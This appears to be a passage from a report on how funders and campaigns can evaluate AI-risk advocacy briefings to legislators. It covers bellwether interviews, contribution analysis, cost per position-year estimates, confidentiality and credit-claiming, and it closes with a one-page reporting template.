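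Coffman and Reed, in *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation*, describe a cheaper alternative. At least three to five advocates rate each legislator's support and influence from 1 to 4, then rate their own confidence from 1 to 3. If the only evidence is that an aide said in a small meeting that the office loved the issue, the confidence rating has to be 1. Few other tools guard so directly against mistaking politeness for support. The lowest support rating covers both opponents and legislators who have done nothing, so the rating would not change if a campaign persuaded an opponent to stay silent. The ratings also come from the advocates whose work is being judged.

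### Interviews with informed outsiders

The bellwether method measures how far an issue has risen on the political agenda. A bellwether is an influential person whose job requires them to follow many issues, such as a senior official, an editor or a business leader. The Harvard Family Research Project developed the method while evaluating the David and Lucile Packard Foundation's ten-year programme of funding advocacy for universal preschool in California.

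The evaluator first decides which kinds of people matter, then picks individuals, at least half of whom should have no special connection to the issue. The invitation describes the subject only in general terms. Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda* explains that the Californians knew they would be discussing education policy for children, but not that the focus was preschool. The interviewer began by asking which three issues of any kind were at the top of the state's agenda. Later questions narrowed to preschool, who was for and against it, and whether the state would adopt it within five years. If someone names an issue without prompting, it has probably registered with them.

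For AI, an outside evaluator might interview 40 people in Washington in January 2027 about the new Congress's priorities. Suppose ten name AI, but eight of those ten are thinking of jobs or data centres and only two mention loss of control, the campaign's own concern. The campaign could then plan its next round of briefings knowing that it no longer needs to tell people that AI matters, but that few of them are thinking about loss of control.

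These interviews are much weaker evidence that the last round of briefings worked. Interviews in late September 2026 would surely have found more concern about AI than interviews in June, because of the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation. A rise in a small sample may also be due to chance. If 16 of 40 new interviewees named AI a year later, up from ten, chance would produce a gap that large about 15 per cent of the time. The list of interviewees has to stay comparable too. In California the evaluators spoke to 40 people in 2005 and more than 70 in 2008, when they added 30 local figures, so a fair comparison would leave those 30 out.

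An AI-risk group can't easily run these interviews itself, because anyone who sees its name on the invitation will know what the interview is about.

### Contribution analysis

Contribution analysis starts from a result and asks whether the campaign played a real part in it. Mayne (2008), in *Contribution analysis*, divides the work into six steps. They can be tried on Alex Sobel's amendment in the British Parliament about emergency AI shutdowns:

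1. *Set the question.* Did ControlAI's help make a difference to the amendment?
2. *Write down how the help was meant to work, and what could go wrong.* Staff explain the risk and supply text, and the MP adapts it and finds co-sponsors. The MP might have done all this alone.
3. *Gather the existing evidence.* Sobel drafted the text with ControlAI, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it.
4. *Write the story and attack it.* Sobel supports the campaign, so he may have wanted such an amendment before anyone offered to help.
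5. *Look for evidence on the weak points.* Ask his office for earlier drafts, and ask the co-sponsors who approached them.
6. *Revise the story.* The evidence may support "ControlAI supplied wording that an MP used" but not "ControlAI put superintelligence before Parliament".

The output is a written argument, and its quality depends mostly on steps four and five. TASO's *Contribution analysis briefing* quotes Befani and Mayne's standard, which is that it is reasonable to conclude the programme made a difference if the expected steps took place and the evaluator has accounted for the other major influences. The first condition is easy to meet, since the meeting took place and the MP acted. The second takes far more work, and a campaign evaluating itself has little reason to do it well.

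Even a sound contribution story doesn't quantify how much difference a group made. *Tools and Tips* (2021), by the evaluation consultancy Itad, advises against using contribution analysis for questions about return on investment. A funder who reads that a group "contributed" to a bill still doesn't know whether the bill had a 5 or a 95 per cent chance of appearing without the group's work.

### Judging the advocates instead of the results

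Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt think funders who look for such numbers are making a mistake. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, they compared the campaigns for American health reform and for a cap on carbon emissions. Both campaigns had years of preparation and plenty of money, and they used similar strategies. Congress passed health reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might be mainly luck. Tactics also become less effective because opponents learn to answer them and other groups copy them. For example, flooding Congress with phone calls stopped working once everyone did it.

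They therefore want funders to judge organisations rather than projects, and to look mainly for "strategic capacity", the ability to notice political changes early, understand the opposition and change course. A grant officer can assess this by following the politics closely, reading the group's work and finding out whom others in the field listen to. They also recommend funding many groups and judging them as a whole over as long a period as possible.

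The events of September 2026 support part of this argument. No campaign could have planned for Coxon's resignation. A group that had spent the year preparing a bill without winning a sponsor might have looked like a failure in August and well prepared a month later.

But the same reasoning makes failure very hard to detect. In an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, where what matters most is whether the loaded chamber comes round. Suppose a good group has a 2 per cent chance each year of winning the law it wants, and a useless group has none. The good group has an 82 per cent chance of winning nothing in ten years (0.98¹⁰), so a decade without a law is only about 1.2 times as likely for the useless group as for the good one. Teles and Schmitt are right that the lack of a law is weak evidence of a group's skill,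 but this also means a useless group with a good reputation could raise money for ten years before anybody noticed.

A group's reputation is a poor safeguard against misjudging its work. Teles and Schmitt concede that groups competing for money may judge each other too harshly, that friends are too kind, and that all advocates have strong reasons to overstate their own importance. A grant officer who works closely with a group for years may also become a friend and judge it too kindly.

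Teles and Schmitt's article only partly persuaded professional evaluators. Devlin-Foltz, who ran the Aspen Institute's evaluation programme, agreed that it is usually impossible to establish exactly who caused a policy change, but said that evaluators can still help advocates learn and improve. Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer replied that the field had many more tools than the article mentioned. Teles and Schmitt answered that one of those tools listed 43 activities and outcomes to choose from, so anyone using it was relying on judgement anyway and might as well say so.

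Their argument is strongest for laws, which are rare and depend on hundreds of people, and weaker for briefings. A campaign may hold 100 meetings in six months, each with a specific request, and any cosponsorship that follows is dated. Long before Congress passes anything, a campaign with a comparison group can learn something about whether its meetings work. A funder could reasonably judge a group's strategy by its skill and its briefings by their results. Funders can also check adaptability by asking which tactics the group has dropped in the past two years and what evidence led it to drop them, since a group that can't name any is probably not adapting much.

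### What a changed position costs

A funder choosing between briefings and other work needs at least a rough price. One way to calculate it is:

cost per position-year = total cost ÷ (offices briefed × added probability of a changed position × years the change lasts)

A position-year is one legislator holding the new position for one year. The added probability is how much the briefing raises the chance that a legislator takes that position, so the formula doesn't count legislators who would have signed anyway.

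Published costs are scarce. Andrea tells donors that ControlAI got its results with fewer than 15 people and a "small budget", but gives no figure. The estimates below are therefore based on a cost of $200,000 a year per employee, including travel and office space. According to lgonza, ControlAI used 1.2 employees for nine months to brief about 90 congressional offices. At that rate, this would cost $180,000, or $2,000 an office.

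The effects come from Zelizer's first trial and from the veteran who briefed legislators as an outside advocate. Zelizer's gain might carry over as 5 percentage points or as a 60 per cent increase, which would be 1.4 points for a bill with ten House cosponsors. How long each change lasts is an assumption.

| Case | Added probability | Changed positions among 90 offices | Years each lasts | Cost per position-year |
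|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: Zelizer's gain in points | 5 points | 4.5 | 2 | $20,000 |
| Pessimistic: Zelizer's gain as a proportion | 1.4 points | 1.3 | 1 | About $143,000 |
| No effect, as with the outside advocate | 0 | 0 | – | No amount is enough |

A funder who finds all three cases equally likely has to average the position-years rather than the costs, because one of the costs is infinite. The three cases give 9, about 1.3 and 0 position-years, an average of about 3.4, so the expected cost is about $53,000 per position-year. Most of the average number of position-years comes from the optimistic case. It is worth paying to test that case, because a funder who learned that it was wrong would have to more than double the cost estimate.

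The price also depends on whether it includes the researchers, managers and fundraisers needed to support the briefers. If there are two such people for every briefer, including them triples the expected price to about $158,000. A position-year is also a crude unit, because a committee chair who cosponsors a bill can do more for it than a new member can, and a signature on a bill that never gets a hearing may be worth very little.

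Even so, the estimate helps judge scale. At $2,000 an office, briefing all 535 offices once would cost about $1.1 million. ControlAI has proposed a yearly budget of $50 million, so briefings in Congress could account for only a small part of it. A funder would need separate estimates for the rest of the budget, and shouldn't treat a good support rate in Britain as evidence for the whole of it.

### How funders have decided

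The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress for binding safety rules, lost its funding in 2025. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed publicly for donations and argued that funders were spending too much on research and too little on advocacy. Funders seldom publish their reasons for turning a group down, so outsiders know much less about their side.

A funder's reason for refusing to support a group's briefings matters to other groups. The funder might think that briefings don't work, that the group gives them badly, or that its proposals are too ambitious for Congress. A new group could ignore a complaint about how another group gives briefings, but would have to redesign its whole plan if the funder thought briefings didn't work. Funders could help by telling each rejected applicant what evidence would have changed the decision, and by publishing their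 reasons for refusal once a year, without names.

Money for AI policy has also gone to elections, which produce results on a fixed date. These results are easier to observe than a briefing's effect on an aide, but no easier to attribute to the spending, as the win rates of Public First and Leading the Future showed.

The Packard Foundation went further than most funders by paying outsiders to interview people it did not fund. CARE's report on its scorecard was only partly independent, because CARE wrote it with the Aspen Institute. No independent evaluation of an AI-risk briefing programme comparable to Packard's appears to exist. The most detailed analysis, lgonza's of ControlAI, is not independent.

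Without such an evaluation, donors have to rely on the campaigns' own accounts. Andrea writes that ControlAI has "proven" that engaging democratic institutions directly on extinction risk works, and supports this with counts of lawmakers briefed, supporters, debates, videos and media articles. These counts show that a small team has been very busy and has won public support, but to accept the word "proven", a donor would also need to know what would have happened without the team's work.

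### Meetings, secrets and credit

Campaigns are tempted to count meetings because they control how many they hold and can report new ones every month. Suppose one advocate holds 100 meetings with whichever offices accept first, and each meeting raises the chance of a cosponsorship by one percentage point. Another spends longer preparing and holds only 40 meetings, but each raises the chance by five points. On average, the first advocate gains one extra cosponsor and the second gains two, yet a funder who rewards the number of meetings will favour the first. In the Firetail interview, Teles calls figures like report downloads and retweets "vanity metrics", and a meeting count on its own belongs in the same category.

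Campaigns need to record every meeting, because nobody can calculate a support rate or a cost without the total. Funders need to make it safe to report that total honestly. Teles and Schmitt observe that advocates may reveal their difficulties only to people they trust deeply. A funder could promise a second year of money in advance on condition that the group publishes all its results, including a finding of no effect, so that the group would not lose its grant over bad results.

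Confidentiality is a convenient excuse for not publishing results, but it is also a real constraint. An aide who asks a basic question about AI doesn't want to see it reported, and a member who is still deciding may not want opponents to know who has visited. Campaigns can protect both by publishing totals without names. Even then, a campaign should merge any category with fewer than about ten offices into a larger one, because "One of the two Republicans we briefed on the subcommittee now supports us" would identify the member to anyone who knows the subcommittee.

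An outside evaluator can check an organisation's meeting totals without publishing them. The evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement, receives the full list of meetings, picks 20 at random and asks those offices whether the meeting took place and who attended. If a tenth of the listed meetings were false or badly described, a check of 20 would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. Charities already let auditors see their bank records on similar terms.

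Claiming credit for a named legislator's decision is riskier. The legislator will have to defend the decision, and an opponent could use the campaign's claim to portray the member as doing a lobby group's bidding. Colleagues may then give less weight to the member's example, which the campaign had hoped they would follow. The aide who arranged the meeting may also stop responding to the campaign. A campaign should ask the office before publishing any claim about it, and accept a refusal.

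Several groups can also claim credit for the same result. Four advocacy groups endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act. If each told its funders that it had helped produce the bill, the funders' combined reports could count one bill four times. A funder that supports several groups can ask them to submit one joint account of who did what. A charity that says it won a cosponsor has probably also described lobbying, so its accounts should list the cost as lobbying.

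### A one-page reporting template

The example entries below continue the hypothetical lottery from earlier in this report, with invented costs and events. An organisation that ran a campaign without a comparison group should say so and leave the estimated effect blank.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The exact action, the deadline and the date the campaign chose them | Cosponsor the bill by 30 June; chosen on 5 January |
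| Contact | Offices invited, met and not met, and who attended | 100 invited; 60 met, 52 of them through aides alone; 40 refused or did not reply |
| Comparison | Offices not invited, and how the campaign chose them | 100, by lottery |
| Public actions | New supporters in both groups by the same date | 18 among the invited, 10 among the others |
| Estimated effect | The difference, and how easily chance could produce it | 8 points; chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten |
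| Duration | Supporters who remain after a year or after the bill's reintroduction | 12 and 8, so the effect is now 4 points |
| Cost | Everything spent, including overheads, for each extra supporter | $200,000; $25,000 each at first, $50,000 each after reintroduction |
| Other influences | Events, opponents and other groups that reached the same offices | One AI security incident in March; two other groups briefed offices on both lists |
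| Bad news | Withdrawals, mistakes and members who moved the other way | Six invited cosponsors did not sign again; one office now opposes the bill |
| Checks | Who verified the figures, and whether named offices agreed to appear | An outside evaluator confirmed 20 meetings; no office is named |
| Next decision | What the campaign will change because of these results | Test follow-up visits before hiring another briefer |
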